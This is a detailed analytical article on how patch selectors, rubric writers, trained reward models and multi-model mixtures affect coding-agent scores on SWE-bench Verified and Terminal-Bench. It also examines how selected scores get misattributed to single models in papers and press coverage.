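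| GPT-5 scores each patch directly | 37.1% | 50% | 50.2% | 41% |
| Sonnet's rubric, marked by GPT-5 | 40.6% | 63% | 54.2% | 56% |
| Oracle | 51.4% | 100% | 65.6% | 100% |

Much of the gain needs no strong model at all. Picking the patch that most resembles the others is plain text comparison, and it accounts for 10.6 of the 18.0 points gained on Qwen3-32B's patches and 8.0 of the 14.6 on Qwen3-Coder's. Sonnet and GPT-5 together add another 7.4 and 6.6 points. (The same kind of rule added less than two points to GPT-5.4 nano's patches in the experiment by Sunkaraneni and colleagues, so it isn't always this effective.)

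The harness matters here too. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, lists Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B at 51.6% in OpenHands, another open-source harness, with no selection. That is 12 points above the same model's 39.6% average in the Scale AI experiment and only 2.6 points below the 54.2% it reached there with two frontier models choosing among 16 attempts. The selection gain is still real, since all the selectors worked on the same patches. But a reader who compared 54.2% with the model's usual published score, instead of its average in the same experiment, would think selection had added very little.

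### How much of the solution the selector writes

The stronger model does a different amount of the work in each of these methods.

GPT-5 does the least work in direct scoring, where it reads an issue and a patch and returns a number between 0 and 1 for how likely the patch is to be correct. Comparing two patches is similar, except that the output is a preference. To judge well, the model may have to work out what is wrong in the code, and some prompts ask for such a diagnosis, but spotting mistakes in the code it is given can also be enough.

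To write tests, the stronger model has to understand the bug well enough to reproduce it. Sonnet writes a test file for each issue, and the system runs every candidate against it. The tests contain the inputs that trigger the bug and the results a correct program should give, but they don't specify how to fix it.

Sonnet's rubric for Django task 13417 goes much further. Django's `ordered` property should be True only when a database query returns its results in a definite order, but it is also True for some grouped queries that don't. The rubric names the file, the property and the lines to change (1218 to 1230). It also gives the missing condition, which is to return False when the query has a grouping and its only ordering is the Django model's default. A competent programmer could write the patch from those items without reading the issue. Other items are less specific, and many only forbid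 side effects, but Sonnet had practically solved this task in English before GPT-5 looked at any patch.

In similarity scoring, Sonnet writes its own complete fix for the bug, and GPT-5 rates each of the weaker model's patches from 1 to 5 by how closely it matches Sonnet's. This is useful as an experimental comparison but makes little sense in a product, which could just submit Sonnet's patch.

Using Sonnet's complete patch as a guide led to worse selection than GPT-5's unaided judgement on both pools, so providing more of the solution did not help. The Scale AI team suggests that similarity scoring penalises correct fixes that look different, and that generated tests are brittle because they have to run in the project's environment and also separate good patches from bad ones. A rubric partly avoids both problems because it can describe what should be true of a correct fix without requiring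 particular code.

When GPT-5 marked the official human fixes against Sonnet's rubrics, the fixes earned only 82% of the available weight on average, and they tended to lose marks on items about exactly where to make the change. GPT-5 also reviewed patches that passed the hidden tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. It classed 54% of the failed items as substantive, such as a missed root cause, and 46% as unhelpful, such as a demand for one particular implementation. GPT-5 had also done the original marking, so it was partly reviewing its own work.

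In one of the substantive cases, saving a chart with a small inset plot crashed the plotting library Matplotlib. Qwen3-32B's patch stopped the crash by returning a box of zero size whenever the necessary information was missing. The patch passes the hidden tests, but it lost marks on the rubric because Matplotlib then ignores the inset when laying out the saved image. A maintainer would probably also consider this a flaw, but a selector gets no credit on SWE-bench for avoiding such a patch.

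Letting Sonnet read the repository before writing rubrics helped more with patches from the weaker generator, Qwen3-32B. When Sonnet wrote rubrics from the issue alone, Best@16 fell by 4.0 points on Qwen3-32B's patches and 1.4 points on Qwen3-Coder's. Best@16 for Qwen3-32B was then about 36.6%, no better than when GPT-5 scored the patches directly.

### Weaker rubric writers and weaker judges

The team also replaced each of the strong models separately when choosing among Qwen3-Coder's patches. With GPT-5 still doing the marking, rubrics from Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave a score of about 54%. Rubrics from Qwen3-Coder or Meta's Code World Model gave about 45%, and rubrics from Qwen3-32B about 43%. A random draw scores 39.6%, so replacing Sonnet with Qwen3-Coder, which wrote the patches, removes nearly two-thirds of the gain over random selection. It also lowers the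 score below the 47.6% from simple text comparison.

Formatting failures explain some of this difference. Qwen3-32B produced a readable rubric file for only 74.6% of tasks, and without one every patch scores zero. But even if the remaining tasks had improved at the same rate, its gain would have risen only from roughly 3.4 points to under five, so most of the difference must come from what the rubrics contain.

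The choice of judge mattered much less. Sonnet's rubrics gave 52.6% with GPT-5 mini as the judge, 54.2% with GPT-5 at low reasoning effort and 55.0% at high effort. The paper gives an uncertainty of about 2.2 points on each figure, so these differences could be noise. A small difference makes sense if the rubric has already turned a hard question ("does this patch fix the bug?") into 20 easy ones ("does this patch change that method?"). But GPT-5 mini is a capable model, and the experiment doesn't show whether Qwen3-32B could have judged its own patches.

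When Opus 4.5 writes rubrics for choosing among Qwen3-Coder's patches, the system solves about 54% of the tasks, compared with 76.8% when Opus writes the patches itself, with one attempt and a bare shell. The harnesses differ, but probably not by enough to account for 22 points. The main reason to build such a system anyway is cost. Sonnet's rubrics cost about $0.25 per task to write, and marking 16 patches brings that to $0.29, before the cost of generating the patches. Having Sonnet write a complete reference patch cost $0.64. The rubric saves money, but the system fails on many tasks the more expensive model could have solved. Rubrics can also be used to score attempts during training, where the aim is to improve the small model.

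The team also fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on 2,000 of Sonnet's rubric-writing runs. The fine-tuned model wrote better rubrics than the original and selected patches better than a version of Qwen3-32B fine-tuned to classify them as right or wrong. This selector runs without Sonnet but still depends on it through the training data.

### Whether the selector has to be stronger

The rubric experiment suggests that an untrained selector has to be a better programmer than the generator. A selector trained for the job doesn't.

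Shum, Hui and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-RM*, built a selector from Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model with 30 billion parameters that uses only 3 billion of them for each token. The selector reads an agent's full trajectory and final patch and answers a single question with YES or NO: did the agent resolve the issue? If *l*_Y and *l*_N are the log-probabilities of the two answers, the score is

$$r=\frac{e^{l_Y}}{e^{l_Y}+e^{l_N}}$$

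The system submits whichever of 32 candidates scores highest. Qwen3-Coder-Flash solved 51.6% of the tasks in single attempts and 62.0% with the selector. Qwen3-Coder-Max solved 67.0% and 74.6%. Flash is another name for Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B, so it was the same size as the selector. Max is much larger and far better at programming than the selector, which still raised Max's score by 7.6 points.

Older selectors had more active parameters than SWE-RM but did worse. The SWE-Gym verifier, built on a 32-billion-parameter model, scored 51.2% on the Flash candidates and 65.4% on the Max candidates, slightly below a single attempt in both cases. It was trained on 2,636 examples, compared with about 100,000 for SWE-RM. In Shum and colleagues' tests, selectors trained on fewer than 5,000 examples could get worse as the number of candidates grew. One wrong patch with a mistakenly high score is enough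 to fail a task, and each extra candidate raises the chance of such a score.

The amount of text a selector can read also affects the result. With a limit of 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word), SWE-RM could score only 0.5% of the trajectories, so it was choosing almost at random, and the result was 66.8%. With 32,000 tokens, the limit of the SWE-Gym verifier, it could score 12.5% of them and reached 67.4%. With 256,000, it could score them all and reached 74.4%. Much of the older selectors' weakness may therefore have come from being unable to read the trajectories they were judging.

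SWE-RM did learn partly from a stronger company's model. Its training examples are runs by Qwen3-Coder-Flash, Qwen3-Coder-Max and Claude Sonnet 4. But the labels came from running tests on the patches, so no stronger model told it which ones were right. Shum and colleagues also trained versions of the selector on different mixtures of runs:

| Source of the training runs | Score on Flash's patches | Score on Max's patches |
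|---|---|---|
| The generator's own runs | 58.6% | 71.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4's runs | 58.2% | 70.6% |
| Both | 59.6% | 70.2% |

None of these differences exceeds seven tasks out of 500. A selector trained only on Flash's successes and failures still gained seven points over a single attempt by Flash. Claude's runs were therefore not essential for choosing patches, although mixing them with Flash's made the selector's scores for Flash better calibrated, meaning closer to the real chance of success. The selector needed many attempts and a reliable record of which ones had worked.

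A second trained selector has a larger reported gain, but that gain isn't evidence on the same question. In *SWE-World*, Sun, Song and colleagues (2026) trained SWR-32B to predict test results without executing any code. Their generator, a fine-tuned version of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, solved 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified with one attempt and 68.2% when SWR-32B chose among eight attempts.

However, SWR-32B receives the grading tests and the official fix when it makes its predictions. Its prompt instructs it to compare the agent's patch with the official one, and includes an analysis of the bug that GLM-4.6, a larger model, wrote after seeing the official fix. The generator receives none of this. The paper explains the set-up in its method section and prints the prompts in an appendix, but the abstract gives the 68.2% without mentioning the set-up.

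The 68.2% is therefore closer to the score of an oracle that makes occasional mistakes than to a fair Best@8. Sun and colleagues also ran two earlier selectors on the same kind of pool, which judge a candidate from the agent's run rather than from the answer. They reached 59.4% and 59.6%, gains of about 4.5 points rather than 13.2. A better selector might gain more without the answers, but these smaller gains are the ones to use when estimating what selection can add to this generator. *SWE-Master* reports a rise from 61.4% to 70.8% for another 32-billion-parameter model with the same selector, but the same objection applies because it describes the test cases as part of the selector's input.

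Stronger models also supplied much of the training data. SWR-32B was trained on runs by GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2, with reasoning written by a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model that was given the true test results. Fine-tuning the generator, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, on successful runs from GLM-4.6 and MiniMax-M2 raised the share of tasks it solved from 6.2% to 52.0%. That gain from stronger models is far larger than the gain from any selector in this section, and the generator's single-attempt score already includes it.

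### DeepSWE-Preview and the 59% headline

The practice of leading with the selected score is older than these papers. In July 2025, UC Berkeley's Agentica project and the cloud company Together AI released DeepSWE-Preview, a coding model they had trained from Qwen3-32B by reinforcement learning on 4,500 programming tasks. (A 2026 benchmark is also called DeepSWE.) Together AI's *DeepSWE* (2025) reports SWE-bench Verified scores of 42.2% for a single attempt, averaged over 16 runs, 59.0% when a selector chose among 16 candidates, and 71.0% for the oracle. The selector recovered 58% of the available gain.

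The selector combined two methods. One model, trained on correct and incorrect patches, judged each candidate by reading it. Another model wrote tests, and candidates that passed more of them ranked higher. Each method alone added more than 10 points, and the combination did better than either. Most of the gain came from the first eight candidates, which were enough to reach 57.9%.

Together AI's post opens with the 59%, says that it involved "test-time scaling" (spending more computation when the model is used), and puts the other two scores in brackets. The overview on the model's download page, Agentica's *DeepSWE-Preview*, credits the 59.0% to "the model" and calls it the best result among open-weight models. The page gives the single-attempt score further down. Crawford's (2025) *DeepSWE*, a Blockchain.News report published the same day, led with a "59% success rate". A post on joshuaberkowitz.us,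 *Reinforcement Learning Powers New Coding Agents*, turned this into "59% Pass@1", which is wrong. The developers had disclosed everything needed to avoid the mistake, but within two or three retellings the selector was no longer mentioned.

The ranking also depended on which score was used. The full system ranked first, but DeepSWE-Preview on its own was behind a smaller model, Devstral-Small, which has 24 billion parameters. In the release's own table, Devstral-Small solves 46.6% of the tasks in single attempts and DeepSWE-Preview solves 42.2%.

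The gain didn't transfer well to other generators either. When Shum and colleagues applied the two halves of DeepSWE's selector separately to other models' candidates, the test-writing half scored 54.6% on Qwen3-Coder-Flash and the reading half 53.2%, compared with 51.6% for a single attempt. On Qwen3-Coder-Max they scored 67.6% and 66.2%, compared with 67.0%. Shum and colleagues did not test the full hybrid, and longer trajectories may have hurt the reading half, which has a limit of 76,000 tokens. Still, a method that added over 10 points to one generator added almost nothing to a stronger one. The gain therefore depended on the generator as well as the selector, an interaction that a crossed experiment would reveal.

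By February 2026 the 59% had lost its importance as a record. The 32-billion-parameter model in *SWE-Master* solved 61.4% with a single attempt.

### Whether such a score overstates the small model

The argument against crediting Qwen3-32B with 40.6% is that anyone who downloads the model and runs it once in the same harness should expect about 22.6%. The other 18 points require the selector. Training on a stronger model's runs is different because the trained model keeps what it learned. Qwen2.5-Coder-32B owes most of its score to larger models, but it doesn't need them when it runs.

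Selection can also hide how unreliable a generator is. A model that solves a task once in 20 attempts has a 56% chance of producing at least one correct patch in 16. With a good enough selector, the task will often count as solved, although the model fails 95% of the time. When Sonnet has written down the file, the method and the condition to add, it is also hard to claim that the small model solved the problem unaided.

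Even if the rubric contains much of the solution, Qwen3-32B wrote every line of every submitted patch without seeing it. The selector only chose one candidate out of 16, which conveys four bits of information, far too little to specify a patch. If Qwen3-32B had produced no correct patches, the score would have been zero with any rubric.

The reply is right about what Qwen3-32B can write. A score of 40.6% means that the model produced a passing patch within 16 attempts for at least that share of tasks, and the actual share, measured with an oracle, is 51.4%. The reply also shows that a rubric's detail isn't evidence of leakage into the code, as long as the generator doesn't see the rubric. If someone gave Qwen3-32B the Django rubric and asked for another attempt, this defence would fail, because Sonnet would then be helping to write the patch.

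But a programmer who has written a correct patch among 16 still has to know which one to submit. Qwen3-32B did this badly when it wrote the rubrics, so the critics are right that the score overstates what the small model can do by itself.

Sonnet wrote the rubrics and GPT-5 graded the patches for both generators, which scored 40.6% and 54.2%. Because the selector was the same, the 13.6-point difference comes from the models that wrote the code, so the score can't be credited to Sonnet alone.

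## A model choosing among a stronger model's solutions

LLM-as-a-Verifier, the method from the Stanford, Berkeley and NVIDIA group, reverses the roles in the rubric experiment. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a cheap and fairly old Google model, chooses among solutions written by much better coding models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5. It reads their finished trajectories, without the grading tests, and picks one. It never edits their code or gives them advice.

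Kwok and colleagues chose such a weak selector partly for practical reasons. Their method needs the probabilities that the selector assigns to its possible answers, and they note that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 don't return these to outside users. Gemini 2.5 Flash does, for up to 20 tokens at a time.

### How the method scores and ranks

For each comparison, Gemini receives the task, one evaluation criterion and the records of two attempts. It rates each attempt on a 20-point scale from incorrect to correct. A language model gives every possible next token a probability, but an ordinary model judge would keep only the rating it writes down and lose the information in the other tokens' probabilities. Suppose a judge with a five-point scale gives one attempt a 90% chance of a 5 and a 10% chance of a 4, and gives the other attempt 60% and 40%. Both get a 5, but their expected ratings are 4.9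 and 4.6, so the first attempt is ahead.

LLM-as-a-Verifier uses the expected rating, averaged over several criteria and several repeats:

$$E=\sum_{g=1}^{G}\phi(v_g)\,P(v_g)\qquad\qquad R=\frac{\text{sum of } E \text{ over all criteria and repeats}}{CK}$$

Here *v*_g is the token for one of the *G* possible ratings, *φ* turns that token into a number, and *P* is the probability the selector gives that token. *E* is the expected rating from a single scoring, and *R* is the attempt's overall score. The main experiments use 20 possible ratings (*G*), eight repeats (*K*) and three criteria (*C*). The criteria are whether the attempt meets every requirement, whether its output has the expected format, and whether its logs are free of signs of failure. Gemini therefore scores each pair of attempts 24 times.

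Each of these settings helps a little. Kwok and colleagues measured how often Gemini rated a successful attempt above a failed one at the same Terminal-Bench task, where guessing would be right half the time. A finer scale raised this rate from 73.1% to 77.5%. Sixteen repeats raised it from 74.7% to 77.5%, but each additional repeat helped less because Gemini tends to make the same mistakes again on hard cases. Using all three criteria together gave 78.3%, compared with 75.2% to 76.4% for any one alone.

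A tournament then turns the ratings into a choice. The software rescales the ratings to run from 0 to 1 and converts the gap between two attempts into a share of a win:

$$P(\tau_i\succ\tau_j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)}}$$

Even the widest possible gap gives the better candidate only 0.73 of a win, so a candidate has to do well across many comparisons. Five candidates form only ten pairs, but 20 form 190, so the July paper describes a shortcut. It arranges the candidates in a random circle and compares each with its two neighbours, once in first position and once in second, to cancel out any preference for a position. It then compares every other candidate only with the leaders, called "pivots". The candidate with the highest average share of wins goes to the grader.

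The largest test of this procedure used 20 attempts per task in Terminus 2, the Terminal-Bench team's harness. The average attempt solved 52.6% of the tasks, and the attempts chosen by the full tournament solved 67.4%. The shortcut with nine pivots reached 67.1% using about a quarter fewer comparisons. An earlier pairwise method, V1, reached 65.9% on the same attempts, so most of the gain doesn't depend on the details of the scoring.

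The comparison counts probably understate how many comparisons the method would need in practice. A full tournament over all 89 tasks would need 16,910 comparisons, but the paper lists 13,111, enough for 69 tasks. The missing tasks are presumably those where all 20 attempts passed or all failed. Skipping them doesn't change the score, but someone with a new bug can't know in advance whether the attempts all passed or all failed, so they would have to run those comparisons too.

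### Why a weaker model can judge a stronger one

A trajectory often contains evidence that is much easier to check than the solution itself. One Terminal-Bench task requires the agent to speed up a slow database query without changing its output. In both of its attempts, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote a faster query and reported that the results matched. In the successful attempt, it waited five minutes for the original query to finish and compared the two outputs directly.

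In the failed attempt, the agent gave up waiting for the original query to finish. It copied the database, added indexes to the copy to speed up the query, and used the copy's output as its reference. Rows that tie in the sort order can come out in a different order on an indexed copy, so the check couldn't show whether the solution matched the real database's output, and the solution failed the hidden test. Gemini 2.5 Flash noticed the faulty check. Noticing it required following what Opus had done, which takes less skill than optimising the query.

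But Gemini tended to treat the fault as minor. When it rated the two attempts on an ordinary five-point scale, it gave them equal ratings in 88 of 100 runs, favoured the right one in 12 and never favoured the wrong one. The expected rating on the same scale was higher for the right one in 69 runs and for the wrong one in 31. On a 20-point scale, the split was 77 to 23. With the 88 ties broken at random, the ordinary ratings would have picked the right attempt in about 56 runs, so using expected ratings clearly helped here.

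Across many tasks, the benefit is harder to see because the paper's accuracy measure counts a tie as an error. When GPT-5.5 rated attempts once in whole numbers, it scored the correct one higher in 74.9% of pairs and tied in 10.9%. Kwok and colleagues then passed GPT-5.5's written reasoning to Gemini and read the probabilities from Gemini, which gave 80.1% and no ties, a gain they count as 5.2 points. But a selector has to submit one attempt even when the scores tie, and choosing by coin toss in those cases would have raised the 74.9% to about 80.4%. With 16 repeats, the coin toss again does slightly better, at 81.6% against 81.2%. In this experiment, the whole advantage seems to come from breaking ties, which a coin toss can do without extra computation.

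The same experiment shows that a stronger selector would choose better. With 16 repeats, Gemini judged 77.5% of pairs correctly by itself and 81.2% when it could read GPT-5.5's reasoning.

Weak selectors don't do this well everywhere. *The Self-Verification Cliff*, a study of competition mathematics, found that an external verifier helped only when it was at least as capable as the model it was checking. One plausible reason for the difference is that a weaker model may have little to check in a wrong maths answer except the reasoning, whereas a coding agent leaves error messages, abandoned commands and test output. Neither study tests this explanation.

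### Different candidates in April and July

In their April announcement, Kwok and colleagues list Opus 4.6 among the models that the method outperforms, although Opus 4.6 also wrote all five Terminal-Bench attempts. They are comparing a single Opus 4.6 attempt with a selector's choice from five Opus 4.6 attempts.

By July the candidates had changed on both benchmarks:

| Benchmark and version | Who wrote the candidates | Average attempt | After selection | Oracle |
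|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, April | Opus 4.6, five attempts | 81.8% | 86.4% | – |
| Terminal-Bench 2.0, July | GPT-5.5, five attempts | 83.1% | 86.5% | 92.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified, spring | Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, three attempts each | 76.1% | 77.8% | – |
| SWE-bench Verified, July | Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5, one attempt each | 76.1% | 78.2% | 84.4% |

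The widely quoted 78.2% therefore comes from a pool without Opus 4.6 and does not measure that model's performance. In the spring row, the 77.8% and its baseline come from the description of Kwok and colleagues' code repository, and the list of generators comes from the April note. The two sources presumably describe the same experiment.

The candidate counts don't match either. The April note gives "3 trajectories each" from three models, which makes nine candidates per task, while the July paper gives three. The repository doesn't settle the matter, because its scripts score trajectories collected beforehand rather than generating new ones. The July pool's average is exactly the mean of its three members' scores on the official leaderboard (76.8%, 75.8% and 75.8%), so its attempts are probably the runs behind those entries. If the April pool also came from leaderboard runs, the note may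 have meant three trajectories in total.

In the July figures, Gemini recovered 38% of the available gain on Terminal-Bench and 25% on SWE-bench Verified, where its lead over the pool's best member was only 1.4 points.

The July gain on Terminal-Bench is small, at about three tasks. An average GPT-5.5 attempt solved 74 of the 89 tasks, the selected attempts solved 77, and a perfect selector would have solved 82. If the five attempts disagreed on 16 tasks and were right half the time on those, which fits the published figures, choosing attempts at random would do at least as well as Gemini about one time in ten. The 20-candidate test is much better evidence that the method works, since luck is very unlikely to produce a gain of 13 tasks.

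### Which models the system beat

The July paper lists several rivals that the 86.5% surpasses on Terminal-Bench, including Claude Mythos in the Terminus 2 harness, at 82.0%. But GPT-5.5 in Capy, the harness that Kwok and colleagues used, already beat Mythos with an average of 83.1% before Gemini chose among its solutions. The Mythos score is also an average over five attempts at each task, with no selection among them, according to the reference page *Terminal-Bench 2.0*. GPT-5.5 in Capy needed selection to overtake only one listed rival, GPT-5.5 in the NexAU-AHE harness, at 84.7%. With selection, it leads that rival by less than two tasks.

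Machine Heart's headline was *Surpassing Claude Mythos and GPT‑5.5*, but in the July experiment GPT-5.5 wrote every solution the system submitted.

The harness affected scores far more than the selector. A single attempt by Opus 4.6 scored 62.9% in Terminus 2, 74.7% in Terminus-Kira and 81.8% in ForgeCode, a spread of about 19 points. Selection added 4.6 points in ForgeCode. In Terminus-Kira, selection scored 79.4%, 4.7 points above the official score for a single attempt.

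The July paper also reports that selection reached 71.2% in Terminus 2, with GPT-5.3-Codex writing the candidates. The paper compares this with single attempts by Opus 4.6 (62.9%) and Gemini 3.1 Pro (68.5%), neither of which wrote any of the candidates. It presents the result as evidence that the gains carry over to other harnesses, but without GPT-5.3-Codex's own average, we can't tell whether the 71.2% is due mostly to selection or to a good generator.

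On Terminal-Bench, at least one of GPT-5.5's five attempts is correct on 92.1% of tasks, but individual attempts often fail on tasks the model can solve. The results show that Gemini 2.5 Flash can recognise better work, but they are not evidence that it could complete any of the tasks itself. The abstract on Kwok and colleagues' laboratory page credits both scores to the framework and names neither the models that generated the solutions nor the one that chose among them.

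The group has also built TurboAgent, a tool that could make this harder to trace. It sits between a coding product such as Claude Code and the company that serves the model, sends each request to the model several times, and returns the response the selector chooses. The coding product needs no changes, and Kwok and colleagues note that TurboAgent also works with existing benchmarks such as Terminal-Bench. A leaderboard entry from such a run could list one harness and one model and look like an ordinary single attempt.

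TurboAgent also chooses while the agent is still working, so each choice affects what the agent does next, and the oracle ceiling for finished candidates doesn't apply. In a related test, choosing among nine possible actions at each step, instead of taking the first, raised Gemini 3 Flash's Terminal-Bench score from 49.8% to 54.3%.

### CodeMonkeys and other teams' submissions

Ehrlich, Brown and colleagues (2025) had already built a pool of solutions from leaderboard entries in January 2025, in *CodeMonkeys*. (Azalia Mirhoseini of Stanford co-wrote both this paper and LLM-as-a-Verifier.) On SWE-bench Verified, they report 57.4% for a system that can fix a bug by itself and 66.2% for choosing among the pooled solutions.

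Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote and chose all the patches behind the 57.4% score. A small Qwen model first read every Python file outside the test folders and flagged the relevant ones. Sonnet then made ten attempts at each task. In each attempt, it wrote a patch and a script meant to reproduce the bug, ran the script, and revised both for up to eight rounds.

The system ran all ten scripts on all ten patches and kept the three patches that passed the most scripts. Sonnet then picked one of the three, and could first write new tests to tell them apart. A random draw from the ten patches would have scored 45.8% and an oracle 69.8%. Selection closed 48% of the gap between those scores. The run cost about $2,300, and the final selection stage made up less than 6% of it.

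When Sonnet chose among all ten patches, it did worse than simply taking the patch that passed the most scripts. It did better than that method only after the filter had cut the choice to three patches.

For the 66.2%, Ehrlich and colleagues took the patch that CodeMonkeys had chosen for each task and added the patches from the top four entries on the public leaderboard. They called this pool the "Barrel of Monkeys" and had Sonnet choose among the five patches:

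| Whose patches | Tasks solved, of 500 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Blackbox AI Agent | 314 | 62.8% |
| CodeStory | 311 | 62.2% |
| Learn-by-interact | 301 | 60.2% |
| devlo | 291 | 58.2% |
| CodeMonkeys | 287 | 57.4% |
| **Sonnet's choice among the five** | **331** | **66.2%** |
| Oracle | 404 | 80.8% |

CodeMonkeys was the weakest of the five. It solved 287 tasks alone and the combined system solved 331, so at least 44 of the combined system's correct patches came from other teams. The pool had a correct patch for 404 tasks, and for 117 of them only the other teams had one. Sonnet's selection added 3.4 points, or 17 tasks, over the best member alone.

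To run this system on a new bug, someone would also need the four other agents, and the $2,300 doesn't include the cost of running them. Ehrlich and colleagues chose those agents by their rank on the same 500 tasks, so the grading tests helped determine whose patches Sonnet would see, although Sonnet never saw the tests.

Choosing was harder in this pool, where selection recovered 27% of the available gain, compared with 48% for CodeMonkeys' own patches. A random draw would have scored 60.9%, by the paper's count. One likely reason for the difficulty is that the four leaderboard entries came without the test scripts that helped sort CodeMonkeys' candidates. CodeMonkeys' own entry had also been through a round of selection, which removes some of the mistakes that are easy to spot.

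The paper gives the ensemble its own name and states, both in the abstract and under the results table, that the patches came from existing submissions. It also compares the pool's 80.8% oracle score with the 71.7% that OpenAI had reported for its o3 model, but notes that the two aren't directly comparable because o3 had one attempt and the pool had five.

### DeepSeek V4 Flash choosing among its own solutions

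The 57.4% for CodeMonkeys came from a model choosing among its own solutions, and in August 2026 the LLM-as-a-Verifier project reported another result of this kind. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weights model, made five attempts at each task in Terminal-Bench 2.1 and then chose among them. The reported score rose from 79% to 88%, above Claude Fable 5's score and at about an eleventh of its cost. The July paper predates this run, so it doesn't document the harness, the number of scoring calls or the prices behind the comparison.

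Credit is much easier to assign here than in April. DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote every solution and made every choice, so the 88% is its own score, given five attempts and the selection software. Readers could still misinterpret the comparison with Fable 5.

Fable 5 also made five attempts at each task, but its scores are averages over all five, according to Digital Applied's (2026) account of Anthropic's system card. The official Terminal-Bench leaderboard also asks entrants for five attempts per task. Averaging makes a score more precise but doesn't raise it, as selection did for DeepSeek. With one attempt each, DeepSeek's 79% is below every published figure for Fable 5: 84.3% from Anthropic and, on the leaderboard, 83.1% in Claude Code and 80.4% in Terminus 2. Selecting among five Fable 5 attempts would probably raise its score too.

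Fable 5's figure doesn't measure one model alone either, because some trials triggered a safety fallback to Opus 4.8. R&D World's *Agentic coding benchmark* (2026) reports that this happened in 20.9% of the trials in Anthropic's run.

The lead over Fable 5 is between 3.7 and 7.6 points, depending on which Fable 5 score is used. With 89 tasks and one submission for each, the 88% score has a standard error of about 3.4 points, so the smaller lead could easily be due to chance.

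DeepSeek's starting point is also uncertain. *DeepSeek Pushes the Frontier Again* reports that the company's own score for the build it released on July 31 is 82.7%. According to noze's *DeepSeek V4 Flash 0731*, DeepSeek measured this in its own harness, and the April preview had scored 61.8%. The project's 79% is far too high for the preview, so it probably comes from the July build in a different harness. Measured from 82.7%, the gain from five attempts and a selector would be about five points instead of nine.

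Even so, nine points is a large gain for self-selection. An oracle can't score above 100%, so DeepSeek must have recovered at least 43% of the available gain over its own average. In July, Gemini 2.5 Flash recovered 38% when it chose among GPT-5.5's attempts. *The Self-Verification Cliff* found that, on 86 competition maths problems, GPT-5.4-mini recovered 36% of the gain available from choosing among eight of its own answers, and Gemini 3.5 Flash recovered 43%. In that study, the model that was better at producing correct answers also had the larger gap between the share of problems it could solve and the share for which it picked a correct answer.

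The gain may not carry over to other benchmarks. *SWE-VERIFIER* reports that the project's method added only 1.7 points to DeepSeek V4 Flash's score on SWE-bench Verified.

The August score of 88% also can't be compared directly with the April score of 86.4%, which came from the benchmark before its tasks were repaired. Terminal-Bench 2.1 fixed faulty tasks, including some that depended on outside software that later changed, some with limits too tight for a valid solution to finish, and some with instructions that didn't match the tests.

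The cost figure of "an eleventh" is fair only if it covers all five DeepSeek attempts and every scoring call. It also depends on which model is used for comparison. On Vals AI's Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaderboard, the later Fable 5.1 cost $3.07 per task. If Fable 5 cost about the same, an eleventh of that would be about 28 cents. By October 1, Claude Opus 5.5 scored 87.6% on the same leaderboard without a selector, at 50 cents per task.

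## Multi-model systems presented as one model

When a selector picks among finished candidates, each submitted patch comes from one model, so a tester can count how often each model's patches were correct. Other systems combine models earlier. Some choose a model before work starts, some switch models partway through a task, and some have several models plan, write and review one solution. The model or program in charge, called an *orchestrator*, sends work to other models, called workers, and returns one answer under its own name.

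### Choosing a model instead of a solution

A *router* reads the task and hands it to one worker. It resembles a selector with one candidate per model, except that it has to choose before any candidate exists, and this lowers its ceiling. If worker *j* has a chance *p*ᵢⱼ of solving task *i*, the best possible router has an expected score of

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\max_j\,p_{ij}$$

Suppose two models each have a 50% chance of solving any task and fail independently. A router, which chooses a model before any patch is written, would solve at most 50% of tasks on average, while a perfect selector choosing between both finished patches would solve 75%. A router can beat the better model only if the two are good at different tasks. Credit is still simple to divide because one model writes each solution, and the fair baseline is the best worker model's score on its own.

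*Fallback*, as from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, is routing by a fixed rule in which the second model runs only when something stops the first. A log of the switches shows which model did each task, unless a switch happened partway through it.

When models work together on a task, it is much harder to measure how much each one contributes to the score. One model may find the bug, another may write the fix and a third may notice that the fix breaks something. There is no set of finished candidates, so the random baseline and the oracle score from earlier sections don't apply. A tester can still remove one model and run the whole benchmark again, but the result depends on which other models remain. A model that adds five points to one combination may add nothing to another that already contains a similar model. Three models have seven possible combinations, counting each model alone, and few developers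 will pay to run the benchmark on all of them.

### Drawing a model at random for each step

In August 2025 the SWE-bench team tried the simplest possible form of step-by-step mixing. At each turn, mini-SWE-agent sent the whole history of the run to either GPT-5 or Claude Sonnet 4, drawn at random. Nothing else changed, including the prompts. On 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, the mixture solved more than either model alone:

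| Models | Tasks solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| **GPT-5 and Sonnet 4** | **39** |
| Sonnet 4 alone | 33 |
| GPT-5 alone | 32 |
| GPT-5 mini alone | 32 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro alone | 29 |
| GPT-5 nano alone | 16 |
| GPT-5, Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 33 |
| GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 |
| GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini | 31 |
| GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano | 20 |

A lead of six tasks out of 50 is weak evidence, especially because this was the best of five combinations. It would be statistically significant at the usual 95% level only if the mixture and Sonnet 4 differed on at most nine tasks. However, the pair also beat both of its members on the full benchmark. When the two models alternated strictly instead of being drawn at random, they solved 333 of the 500 tasks (66.6%), again more than either alone. This cost about 30 cents per task, roughly midway between the two models' own costs.

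No other combination scored higher than its best member. The SWE-bench team notes that GPT-5 and Sonnet 4 were the only two models with nearly equal scores, and that combinations of models further apart tended to score between their members' separate results.

Random alternation ignores which model suits which step, so a mixed system can outscore all of its workers even if the part that assigns the work has no skill. Crediting a gain to a trained orchestrator therefore requires comparing it with random selection from the same workers.

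### How Fugu picks a worker

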